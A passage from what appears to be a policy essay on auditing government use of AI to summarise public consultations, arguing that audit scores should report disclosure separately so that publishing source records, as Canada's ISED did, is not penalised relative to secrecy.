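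The greatest danger is that openness could lower a government's score. Geist and BetaKit could criticise Canada's summary because ISED had published the material behind it, and Scassa points out that other departments have probably used AI on consultations without disclosing it. A department that released only a polished summary would have faced fewer awkward recounts. To avoid rewarding secrecy, an audit should report disclosure as a separate result, above the other rows, and never score missing data as average. Where missing records could change a result, the audit can give the range of possible results, as for the unpublished Australian submissions, and the government can narrow that range by publishing the records.
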